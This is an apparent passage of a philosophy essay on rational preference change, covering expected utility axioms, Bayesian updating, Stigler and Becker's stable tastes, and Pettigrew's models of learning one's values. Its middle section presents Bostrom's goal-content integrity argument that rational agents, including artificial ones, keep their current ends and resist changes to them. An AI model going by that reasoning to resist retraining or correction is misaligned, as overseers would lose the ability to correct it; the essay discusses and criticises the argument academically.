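# Rational Preference Change, Bayesian Updating and Extreme Gambles

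## Preferences, utility functions and Bayesian updating

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In the standard version, expected utility theory, a rational agent revises its beliefs by a precise rule whenever it gets new evidence. The theory has no such rule for values. An agent may start out wanting almost anything, and its wants stay the same while its beliefs improve. But people do come to want different things, and philosophers disagree about whether such a change can be rational in itself or is just something that happens to a person. Gambles that offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize are also a problem for the assumption of fixed values.

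### What preferences rank

A preference is an agent's ranking of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a comparative evaluation that is subjective because it belongs to a particular agent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee need not think tea is better in any impersonal sense. Agents rank both outcomes (the ways things can turn out for them) and the acts that lead to those outcomes.

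Most acts can lead to more than one outcome, depending on facts the agent does not control. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory its best-known form, therefore treated an act as an assignment of one outcome to each possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the broader term "gamble" for both acts in Savage's sense and lotteries, whose outcomes have stated probabilities. Going out without an umbrella is therefore a gamble, even though it involves no money.

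Suppose someone is choosing between a picnic and the cinema on Saturday. The relevant states are rain and dry weather. The picnic will be wet if it rains and dry if it doesn't, while the film will be the same either way. This person likes a dry picnic best, then the film, then a wet picnic.

Treating the film as one outcome assumes that the person doesn't mind sitting indoors on a sunny day. If they did mind, "film in the rain" and "film in the sunshine" would have to be separate outcomes, because an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of lemonade, which is better on hot days than on cold ones, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse a description to have a single value.

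To decide what to do on Saturday, we need to know how far apart the three outcomes are in value, as well as how they rank. If the chance of rain is 0.3 and we score the dry picnic 10, the film 6 and the wet picnic 0, the picnic averages 7 and beats the film. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 give the same ranking of outcomes, but now the film wins by 9 to 7.

### The axioms and the theorem

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure the distances with lotteries. An experimenter offers the person a choice between the film for certain and a lottery that yields a dry picnic with probability *p* and a wet one otherwise, and adjusts *p* until the person does not care which they get. If that happens at 0.6, the film lies six tenths of the way from the wet picnic to the dry one, so it scores 6 on a scale from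 0 to 10.

The method only works on an agent whose preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out what that requires in four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B also ranks a lottery between A and some third thing C at least as high as the same lottery with B in A's place.
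- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.

They proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function *u*, a way of attaching numbers to outcomes, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

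EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to converting Celsius into Fahrenheit. In the picnic case, multiplying by 4 and adding 1 turns 10, 6 and 0 into 41, 25 and 1. The picnic now has an expected utility of 29 and the film 25, so the person still prefers the picnic.

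It follows that no outcome has a utility on its own. Preferences determine only how the gaps between utilities compare, so doubling every number does not change the agent's values or make the agent care twice as much about everything. Comparing gaps also gives a meaning to very large utilities. If a prize is worth ten million on the picnic scale, the person would be indifferent between a certain dry picnic and a gamble that gives a one-in-a-million chance of the prize and a wet picnic otherwise.

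All four axioms have critics. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent who violates the axiom accepts a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues similarly against almost every violation of the axioms. Continuity looks doubtful to people who say they would never risk death for ten dollars, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

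The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample to Independence in 1953. In one version, an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each case. Many of the same people choose the second lottery. But the second pair of options is the first pair with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides. Independence implies that this removal should make no difference, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both choices.

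One reply is that winning nothing after turning down a sure prize is a different and worse outcome than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. Redescribing the outcomes this way removes the conflict. The reply is reasonable in this case, but with enough redescription any pattern of choice can be made consistent. Similarly, when a person's tastes seem to change, one can always say that the person wanted something more specific all along. So expected utility theory needs an independent limit on what counts as a distinct outcome before we can use it to distinguish a changed value from an unchanged one.

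### A description of an ordering

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, the preferences come first and the numbers summarise them. The film got its utility of 6 from the person's indifference between the film and a 0.6 chance of a dry picnic, so the 6 can hardly have produced that indifference. Utility on this reading is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, "simply a convenient way to represent an ordering". It is natural to reverse this order and think that the person goes on the picnic because the picnic has a utility of 7. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) begins with this temptation, as it affects students who have just learned to calculate the utility of a gamble and think they are explaining why the agent prefers it.

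Thoma (2021) describes a common, more substantive reading of expected utility theory, on which it refines the everyday explanation of action by belief and desire. In the everyday explanation, a person drinks from a mug because they think there is coffee in it and want coffee. The theory replaces beliefs with probabilities, and desires with utilities or preferences. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, reports that the dispute over how to interpret the theory is unresolved. He concludes that it works best as an "as-if" model, in which people choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

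The theorem doesn't settle which of these views is correct. It establishes that a suitable function exists, whether or not there is a corresponding quantity in the agent's head. It also gives the agent no reason to protect its current preferences. The four axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one time, so an agent that satisfies them on Friday with one utility function and on Saturday with another hasn't violated any of them.

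### How beliefs change

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities are given, but no probabilities are given for events like the weather. Savage proved a second theorem that covers these cases. If an agent's preferences over acts obey his somewhat longer list of axioms, they determine a utility function, again up to the choice of scale and zero point, and a single probability function that represents the agent's beliefs about the states. Decision theorists then add a rule for how those probabilities change over time.

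The rule is conditionalization, or updating for short. On learning some evidence E and nothing more, the agent replaces its probability for each hypothesis H with its earlier probability for H *given* E. Bayes' rule supplies the number:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

On Saturday morning the person hears a forecast of rain. The forecasters predict rain with probability 0.9 when it will rain and with probability 0.2 when it will be dry. Combining these figures with the initial 0.3 chance of rain gives four possibilities.

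| Possibility | Before the forecast | After a forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and a forecast of rain | 0.27 | about 0.66 |
| Rain, and no forecast of rain | 0.03 | 0 |
| Dry, and a forecast of rain | 0.14 | about 0.34 |
| Dry, and no forecast of rain | 0.56 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks updating into steps, which can be followed down the table. The agent first assigns probability zero to every possibility that the evidence excludes. It then scales up the others by a common factor so that they again sum to 1, which here means dividing 0.27 and 0.14 by their total, 0.41. This keeps their ratio the same, as it should, because the forecast is true in both surviving possibilities and so gives the agent no new reason to favour one over the other.

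The chance of rain has risen from 0.3 to about 0.66. The picnic, which was worth 7, is now worth about 0.34 × 10, or 3.4, and the cinema is still worth 6. So the person switches from the picnic to the cinema, although the value they assign to each outcome has not changed.

Updating also improves decisions, at least in expectation. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser who updates in this way will always look at free evidence that bears on its decision. Before switching on the radio, the person can work out that there is a 0.41 chance of hearing a rain forecast and choosing the film, worth 6, and a 0.59 chance of hearing no such forecast and choosing the picnic, which would then be worth about 9.5. Listening therefore has an expected utility of 8.06, compared with 7 for setting off without listening. This calculation scores the later choice by the person's current utilities.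 If switching on the radio also changed their tastes, Good's result would no longer guarantee that they should listen, because they would make the later choice using different utilities.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

The person's preference for the picnic over the cinema was derived. They held it because of what they believed a picnic would lead to, and lost it when they stopped believing this. Their preference for a dry picnic over a film was fundamental because, in the example, it did not depend on beliefs about further consequences.

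Now suppose that, instead of hearing a forecast, the person has seen several very good films and grown fonder of the cinema. The film now has a utility of 8, on a scale where a wet picnic is 0 and a dry one is 10. The chance of rain is still 0.3, so the picnic's expected utility is still 7. They go to the cinema, as before, but this time because a fundamental preference has changed rather than a belief about the weather.

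An observer who saw only the trip to the cinema could not tell the two stories apart, but could do so by asking a few more questions. After the forecast, the person will accept worse odds than before in a bet on rain, and is still indifferent between the film and a 0.6 chance of a dry picnic. After the run of good films, the person bets on rain as before, but is now indifferent between the film and a 0.8 chance of a dry picnic.

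In real cases, it is harder to tell a change in beliefs from a change in the value of an outcome. Perhaps the dry picnic scored 10 only because the person expected an old friend to be there. When they learn that the friend is away, the score falls. This looks like a change in the value of the outcome, but the outcome's description was incomplete because it left out the friend. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dealt with this in a 1977 model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, by assigning fixed utilities to entire possible worlds, descriptions so complete that they leave nothing more to learn. The utility of anything less specific, such as "a picnic on Saturday", is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Evidence changes these probabilities but not the utilities of the worlds. The model accounts clearly for derived preference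 change, but it is no evidence that fundamental preferences stay fixed, because Jeffrey assumes that they do.

Conversely, new information can cause a preference change that is not a derived one. A letter with news of a death may leave someone with no taste for company, but this new preference doesn't follow from the news together with what they wanted before. The letter caused the change but did not give a reason for it in the way the forecast gave a reason to skip the picnic.

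It is fairly hard to deny that fundamental preferences sometimes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of children outgrowing their favourite activities and appetites varying with blood sugar and hormones. It would be strange to insist that only beliefs had changed in these cases. But a hormonal change is not a reason to prefer something, and such examples leave open whether a fundamental preference can ever change *rationally*, in response to something that counts in favour of the change, and if so by what rule.

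Extreme gambles, which have a very small probability of an enormously good or bad outcome, raise a different question. Someone who has settled on the cinema might learn that the picnic carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize so good that its expected utility outweighs every other consideration. If they still want to see the film, must they change their values to remain consistent, or change their decision rule?

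## The view that only beliefs change rationally

On a widespread view, a rational agent revises its beliefs but not its ends. People who hold this view can mean different things by it. Some economists say that we never need to assume that fundamental preferences change. Many philosophers accept that they change but deny that the change can be rational or irrational. Writers on artificial agents often argue that a rational agent will try to keep whatever ends it has. One could accept any of these claims and reject the others.

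### Stable tastes

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) went furthest. The title of their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is a Latin proverb meaning that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it to mean that argument has to stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Their preferred reading is that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains: they are there, they will be there next year, and they are the same for everyone. In their view, when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes and never explain it by a change in tastes.

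To make this work, Stigler and Becker separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. Concert tickets, heroin and fashionable jackets are inputs that people combine with time and skill to produce what they care about, such as music appreciation, euphoria or social distinction. The utility function ranks these final products, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Music appreciation has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is the money and time a person needs to produce a little more of it.

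The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it tends to become. Stigler and Becker explain this without any change of taste. Suppose that a listener's time is worth $20 an hour. A novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music, so a unit costs $20. After some years of concerts, the listener can follow what the composer is doing and gets two units from an hour, at $10 each. They now consume more music appreciation, just as they would eat more apples if apples halved in price, but they still rank music against everything else as they did before.

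In this model, people spend more and more time on music only if their demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that consumption rises more than in proportion when the price falls. If the lower price leads them to go from 4 units of appreciation a week to 10, their listening rises from 4 hours to 5. If they go only from 4 units to 6, it falls to 3 hours.

An hour of music also builds skill for later, which makes it cheaper than it looks. Stigler and Becker write the shadow price as

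π = w/MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour produces, and A is the value of the listening time that today's experience will save in future. Young people have more years in which to benefit, so A tends to be larger for them and to approach zero towards the end of life. Stigler and Becker infer that the habit of music may grow more strongly in the young than in the old.

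For heroin, Stigler and Becker reverse the sign of A, so that each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce. The price of euphoria therefore rises, and the user gets less of it. If the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, they will still take more and more heroin. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as information, true or false, about how much of a commodity a product will yield. They attribute older people's conservatism to their investment in old skills and the few years they have left to profit from new ones.

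### Explanation or redescription

Stigler and Becker foresaw the natural objection that this only moves the change of taste elsewhere and renames it, and they answered with predictions that relabelling alone would not produce. In their theory, unlike in conventional theory, firms in a perfectly competitive market can have a reason to advertise, and that reason may even be stronger the more competitive the market is for the underlying commodity. They also predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use only a little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce it a lot.

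But the assumption of stable tastes may add little to the explanation. In the music model, utility depends on appreciation, which depends on hours of listening and on skill. Substituting one relation into the other makes utility depend directly on hours and skill, with past listening raising the value of each further hour. That is a taste for music that grows with exposure, as Marshall said. Stigler and Becker even offer something close to this as "an alternative way to state the same analysis". The listener buys the same tickets and spends the same hours under either description. To decide whether the skill or the taste has grown, we would need other evidence, such as a test of whether the listener can now hear things in the music that they used to miss.

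There is evidence of this kind for some changes. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli assume that preferences are real mental states, which the brain realises. Heroin interferes with the brain, so there is a known way it could change what a person fundamentally wants. The same is true of brain damage and sleep deprivation, and of healthy processes like growing up and pregnancy. Anyone who thinks that tastes stay constant has to explain why these causes don't change them, which Stigler and Becker do not do.

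Stigler and Becker also claimed that no other approach had comparable generality and power. But as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, a model in which tastes can change is more general, since it includes constant tastes as a special case. The appeal of constant tastes must instead be that they are simple and leave less room for ad hoc explanations. Yet to keep tastes constant in the heroin case, Stigler and Becker had to introduce a commodity called euphoria and make an assumption about the demand for it. Richard Bradley, who develops formal alternatives in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), replied that such assumptions may be just as ad hoc as changes of taste.

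The drawback of this view is easier to see over a lifetime. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a child who wants to be a firefighter and ends up preferring to be a tax accountant. We can always describe careers finely enough to make this a case of learning. But a person who only learns is dynamically consistent, meaning that in each situation they carry out the plan they previously preferred for it. So at six, the child must already have preferred accountancy on the condition that they learned everything the adult would later know. The theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List accept that one could build such a model, but they object that it requires people to have implausibly many beliefs and preferences.

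I think these objections would be decisive if Stigler and Becker were describing what goes on in people's heads. But their thesis is more modest. They argue that economists may *usefully* treat tastes as stable, and the objections do less damage to that claim.

Strohmaier and Messerli recommend trying explanations like theirs first, because it is too easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by saying that people's tastes have changed. But even where their explanation succeeds, it may not reduce the change to a change of belief. The experienced listener has acquired a skill, which nobody does by conditionalizing on evidence.

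All of this assumes that people have fundamental preferences. Bradley doubts that they do, because he thinks even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that, in their example, the letter about a death destroyed a preference that did not rest on any other. They add that if every preference rested on another, the chain would have to be endless or circular. A finite brain cannot store an endless chain. In a circular one, someone would, oddly, prefer philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefer thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance. People also often have brute tastes, such as liking the smell of old books more than Chanel No. 5. Happy childhood reading may have caused that taste, but no further preference justifies it.

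The argument against circles is the weakest of these, since some philosophers think attitudes can support one another without any of them being fundamental. But this view hardly helps a defender of fixed ends, because without fundamental preferences there would be no ends to hold fixed.

### Evidence and ends

Someone can accept that tastes change and still hold that only beliefs change *rationally*, since a cause of a change in taste, such as heroin, is not a reason for it. The classic source for this position is David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire, as Bostrom (2012) summarizes him in *The Superintelligent Will*.

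Humeans usually add that nothing can be evidence for a fundamental preference. The forecast was evidence of rain because it was more probable if rain was coming than if it wasn't. Evidence for a fundamental preference would have to be more probable if the preference were correct than if it weren't, and Humeans deny that such a preference can be correct or incorrect. A person can discover that the grass is damp or that a friend isn't coming, but these discoveries bear on derived preferences, not on the fundamental ones that would remain once the person knew all the facts.

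The claim about motivation does not establish the claim about reasons, because even if nobody acts without a desire, some desires are unreasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He need not be wrong about any fact, and he knows that he will mind the agony when Tuesday comes. Parfit argued that this pattern of concern is irrational. If he is right, the man would become more rational by losing it, without learning anything new. A strict Humean has to say that the man is very unusual but not irrational.

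Bostrom takes no side on this, and says only that such a man could be highly intelligent, meaning good at prediction and planning. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), reports that most people take fundamental preferences as given, and that those who do argue about them mostly treat the dispute as a moral one. He thinks such preferences can be rational or irrational, but describes this as a minority position. Parfit's case gives that position some support, but doesn't show what would play the role of evidence in less bizarre cases, such as a choice between music and mountaineering.

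### Choosing a preference

A more abstract argument is that to choose is to take the option one prefers, so an agent needs a preference before it can choose anything. Anyone who calls one set of preferences wise and another foolish is judging by preferences they already have. Nobody can choose their preferences without already having some. The saying that the utility function is not up for grabs makes much the same point.

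This argument comes with an account of learning. On Friday, the person planning a picnic already ranked the film above the picnic if the forecast was for rain, and below it if not. Their probabilities and utilities just represent that large conditional ranking. When they hear the forecast, they rule out the possibilities in which the forecasters didn't predict rain, and go to the cinema because they already preferred the film in the possibilities that remain. On this account, the original probabilities don't change either.

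An agent has no neutral standpoint from which to choose its preferences, and the same is true of its beliefs. Nobody chooses to believe that it will rain, and we judge ways of revising beliefs by standards we already accept. We still call some of those revisions rational. So being unable to choose preferences from scratch does not make every change in them non-rational.

People also use some of their preferences to change others. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. A defender of fixed ends can say that the smoker's true utility function contained this wish from the start, and that a utility function you want to change wasn't really yours. But on that definition, no change of heart could count against the view. We met the same problem when we described careers in ever finer detail.

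### Why agents protect their ends

If an agent can influence its future ends, it will usually have a reason to leave them alone. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and gives the argument for artificial agents in particular, though it applies more widely. Suppose an agent with utility function u could switch to another one, v. If it keeps u, it will later choose the act a that is best by u. If it switches, it will choose the act b that is best by v. Since a is best by u,

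EUᵤ(a) ≥ EUᵤ(b).

The agent is deciding now, so it judges by u, and by u switching never helps and often hurts. In a popular illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, applies the point to all wants, including the wish to follow a norm or be a certain kind of person. An agent that cares about something will, by its current preferences, rate a plan to stop caring about it poorly.

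The inequality assumes that switching affects only which act the agent later chooses from the same set. Bostrom lists four situations in which this assumption may fail.

- Other agents can see its goals and respond to them. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and so gain access to better bargains.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate.
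- It has preferences about its own goals. It might want to become an agent that compassion moves, for example.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth, because it will hardly ever make a difference to a choice.

More generally, the post's author argues that minds need not all develop into agents with fixed utility functions, because results like this one rest on idealisations comparable to the frictionless planes of physics. An agent that keeps discovering new things may find that predicting which of them will unsettle its goals takes more effort than it is worth.

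Bostrom also discusses people who decide to have a child. They may not particularly care for children now, but expect to love the child for its own sake. Perhaps they already want to become someone who loves in that way, or they want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the new love as part of being one.

A defender of fixed ends can accept all of these cases. In each one, the agent's present ends give the agent a reason to change, so the rational step is the *decision* to bring the change about. But a parent who has come to love a child does not love it because parenthood once looked like an interesting experience. The old ends explain why the person became a parent, without settling whether the new love is itself a response to a reason.

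Goal preservation also cannot show that the old ends were more rational. If Gandhi swallowed the pill, he would then have the same argument for refusing the antidote.

### Expecting to change

People often know that their preferences may change and have to plan for it. Ulysses, who foresaw what the sirens' song would do to him, had himself tied to the mast. Since Robert Strotz in the 1950s, economists have represented such problems with decision trees in which the person's probabilities and utilities may differ at each point of choice, and have looked for a rule for choosing. In "sophisticated" choice, the person predicts what their last self will do and works back to the best first step. In "resolute" choice, they settle on a plan at the start and hold their later selves to it. Spohn thinks that each is sometimes right, and that the trees leave out what determines which one is right in a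 given case.

He argues for this with pairs of stories that have the same tree. In one pair, only beliefs change. A patient has an even chance of having a disease, and a traveller's train is equally likely to leave at 8 or at 11.

| | Disease present, or train at 8 | Disease absent, or train at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

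The patient can take a test that has a quarter chance of proving the disease present, a quarter chance of proving it absent, and a half chance of being inconclusive. If the traveller doesn't write down the two times, there is a quarter chance of waking up sure of 8, a quarter chance of waking up sure of 11, and a half chance of remaining unsure. The later probabilities are spread the same way in both cases, but obviously the patient should take the test and the traveller should write a note.

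This pair does not quite prove the point. The test result depends on whether the patient has the disease, but which time the traveller forgets doesn't depend on when the train leaves. When the initial probabilities reflect this difference, the test raises expected utility from 0 to 1 and forgetting lowers it from 0 to −1. Spohn concedes that a finer description might distinguish his examples, though he expects new ones to raise the same problem.

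His other pair is harder because it involves fundamental preferences. Late one evening, someone reads a beautiful travel brochure and wants a €3,000 holiday. They can decide now to book it in the morning, or sleep on it, with an even chance that the desire will have gone. A tourist about to walk down a street of hawkers wants to buy nothing. They can resolve to ignore the hawkers, or listen to them, with an even chance of coming to want the goods. If we score the presently preferred option 1 and the other 0, sticking to the present preference has an expected value of 1 in both stories, and leaving it open has an expected value of 0.5. The goal-preservation argument therefore implies that both people should stick to their present preference. Yet it seems sensible to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers.

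Spohn doesn't insist that these are the only reasonable answers. He suggests that the answer depends on whether the person thinks the later situation is better or worse for making the decision. Most of us trust our decisions more after a night's sleep than after a sales pitch, though someone who treasures their rare enthusiasms might think they decide worse in the calm of the next morning. Spohn does not say how to build this into a decision rule.

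A defender of fixed ends can try to reinterpret the judgement as a belief. Perhaps the person with the brochure thinks that by morning they will have a more accurate idea of how much they would enjoy the holiday. That is plausible, but it implies that tonight's ranking was only an estimate and that people can be wrong about what they want.

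## The view that a change of values is learning what one values

If tonight's wish for a holiday is only an estimate, it must be an estimate of something. Some people hold that we have values we know imperfectly, and that what looks like a change of values is a change in our beliefs about them. This is a middle position. Like the defenders of fixed ends, its supporters think that only beliefs change rationally, but they can treat a change of heart as a discovery rather than something that merely happens to a person.

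People often talk as if they had discovered what they really value. A lawyer who leaves the profession may explain that she thought she wanted a legal career, when really her parents wanted it for her. But a man who cared deeply about football for twenty years and no longer does may say that he has changed, not that he was mistaken about what he valued.

### A value that stays the same

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses a simple theory of unchanging values that resembles Stigler and Becker's account of stable tastes. He calls it the Unchanging Utility Solution. In his main example, a friend offers on Monday to deliver ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate at the end, so he should obviously ask for the chocolate. According to the theory, he values the same thing on both days, the pleasure of eating, and only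 the flavour that provides it changes. To evaluate a whole week, he works out how much of this pleasure he would get at each moment and then combines the amounts, perhaps by adding them up.

Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. The brother replied that he didn't want to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. Gandhi's argument for refusing the pill is the same. It is absurd for broccoli because the brother wants to enjoy his food and dislikes only the taste of broccoli, whereas Gandhi's objection to killing does not depend on whether he would enjoy it.

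The theory is harder to apply to careers. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, so she would find police work frustrating. But she expects that police training would make her value conformity much more, and that police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. It is hard to name anything she wants throughout, comparable to the pleasure of eating. Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always wants to have, at each moment, whatever she endorses then.

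Pettigrew thinks this puts too much emphasis on the moment. Chinara has a strong wish to have written a novel, but expects to stop caring about it once she has finished. While she is writing she doesn't yet have what she wants, and afterwards she no longer wants it, so the theory gives her no reason to start. Yet it would hardly be irrational to spend those years working towards something she valued. He also objects that the theory makes it too easy to give up one's values. It requires Aneri to join the police, however far this takes her from what she cares about now. By the same reasoning, Gandhi should take the pill if he would be sufficiently contented as a killer.

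Aneri's case goes wrong because the theory treats whatever she endorses at a given time as the right standard for that time. We can drop this assumption and suppose that she has one unchanging set of values, which she may be uncertain or mistaken about.

### The U and V model

Call the agent's true utility function U. The agent doesn't know what U is, and has no way to observe it directly. A model of such an agent needs four things:

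- a list of candidate utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, one of which is U
- a probability P(Uᵢ) for each candidate
- a rule V, which gives the probability of each experience on the assumption that a particular candidate is the true one, and so determines what counts as evidence about U
- a rule of choice, which is to take the act with the highest average utility across the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

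In symbols, the value of an act a is

EU(a) = P(U₁)U₁(a) + P(U₂)U₂(a) + … + P(Uₙ)Uₙ(a).

Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, because she placed enormous value on the emotional side of life. Then she lost interest and committed herself to particle physics. To describe this change as learning, suppose she starts with a probability of 0.7 that expressing emotion matters most to her and 0.3 that understanding does. She then spends a summer rehearsing and is bored. By her rule V, boredom has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second.

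| Hypothesis | Utility of the band | Utility of physics | Probability before the summer | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁: expression matters most | 10 | 4 | 0.7 | about 0.37 |
| U₂: understanding matters most | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | about 0.63 |

Before the summer, the band has an expected utility of 7.9 and physics 5.5. Afterwards, the band has about 5.6 and physics about 7.2, so she applies to university. She revises her probabilities by the same rule as the person who heard the weather forecast, and neither candidate utility function changes.

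This model differs from ordinary derived preference change only in what the agent is uncertain about. The picnicker knew how much a dry picnic was worth but was uncertain about the weather, whereas Blandine may know everything about bands and laboratories and still be uncertain how much they are worth.

Supporters of the model disagree about what U is. It might be a fact about the person's own mind, or it might be the objectively correct utility function. Pettigrew calls the second version the One True Utility Solution. On this version, a person's wants are "shadows cast by" their beliefs about what is really valuable, and a new parent who says that holding the baby taught them the importance of family is literally right. Pettigrew thinks this version could handle all of his cases, but only by assuming an extreme and implausible form of objectivism about value.

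### Changes that one can see coming

One attraction of the model is that an agent no longer has to choose between its present values and its future ones. Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is twenty and deciding whether to join the army. She divides her confidence equally between two utility functions. One assigns 9 to being a soldier and the other assigns 1, while both assign 5 to civilian life. The expected utility of being a soldier is therefore also 5, so she is indifferent.

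Effie also knows that by thirty she will be 0.9 sure of one of the two functions, and at present she thinks that either outcome is equally likely, whether or not she enlists. If she comes to admire soldiering, it will be worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 to her, and otherwise 1.8. Averaging over her two possible future selves gives 5, which is what soldiering is worth to her now.

Pettigrew proves that this holds in general under two conditions. The first is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires an agent's present probabilities to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The second is that facts about the world and facts about which utility function is correct are independent of each other.

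We can also use the Reflection Principle to test whether an expected change would be learning. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, wants to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Suppose he is certain that he will then be 0.9 confident that family matters more. If he thought he would reach this opinion by learning, he should already be 0.9 confident of it today. Since he isn't, he must expect the change to happen in some other way. Aneri should reason similarly about police training, because she can predict which way it would push her, and one doesn't expect evidence to push in a known direction.

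Pettigrew abandons the principle because it is too strict as a general rule. Someone about to get drunk may be sure that they will soon feel able to drive, but they should not believe now that they will be able to. This exception supports the test, though, because alcohol is not evidence that one can drive. If Fernando and Aneri describe themselves correctly, the model does not fit them, and they still have to decide which of their values to act on. Pettigrew proposes giving weight to all of these values.

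### Feelings as evidence

Blandine's evidence was boredom. A natural way to fill in the rule V is to treat feelings of pleasure and displeasure in general as evidence about what we value. We usually trust these feelings, as we would an instrument's readings, but we can discount them when we know that something else is affecting them. They are not the values themselves, because someone can enjoy a rival's humiliation without thinking that it is worth having.

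Suppose someone recoils from a plate of snails. Beforehand, they thought there was a 0.3 probability that they valued avoiding snails and a 0.5 probability that they had an inborn reflex against slimy animals. Assume that the two are independent, that either would make them recoil, and that nothing else would. The probability that they would recoil was then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so recoiling raises the probability that they value avoiding snails from 0.3 to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. Then they remember that they have never been able to touch a slug, so they certainly have the reflex. The probability falls back to 0.3, because the reflex would have made them recoil whatever they valued. Statisticians call this "explaining away". If people override their disgust in roughly this way, they are treating it as evidence about what they value.

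One objection is that a disappointing experience teaches us about the experience, not about our values. Perhaps Blandine has merely found out that rehearsals are repetitive. We can test this by looking at her opinion of poetry and theatre. It should stay the same if she has learned only about rehearsals, but if she has learned that expressing emotion matters less to her than she thought, she should expect to care less about poetry and theatre too.

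It is harder to distinguish learning from a real change in Blandine's values, since she would also lose interest in poetry if she simply stopped valuing the emotional side of life. Here the model makes the awkward prediction that an agent learning about a fixed U should become harder to sway as the years go by. Blandine wanted to be a musician for years, and presumably enjoyed playing. Suppose she began with the two hypotheses equally likely and had five enjoyable summers, each four times as probable under U₁ as under U₂. The odds in favour of U₁ would then be 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. One boring summer would cut them to 256 to 1, and she would stay in the band. People do become more set in their ways, but Pettigrew describes Blandine's change as sudden, and sudden conversions in middle age are familiar.

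A supporter of the model can let U itself drift, so that old evidence gradually loses its relevance. This seems sensible to me, and it accommodates the man who went off football. But the supporter then concedes that values sometimes change, and the model gives no way to judge whether the drift is rational.

### Where the rule V comes from

The picnicker could check the forecasters' reliability by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed, and so find out how often they predict rain on dry days. Nobody can compare old feelings with U, because we have no evidence about U except what V counts as evidence. We can therefore learn from experience which U is likely given V, but not whether V was the right rule.

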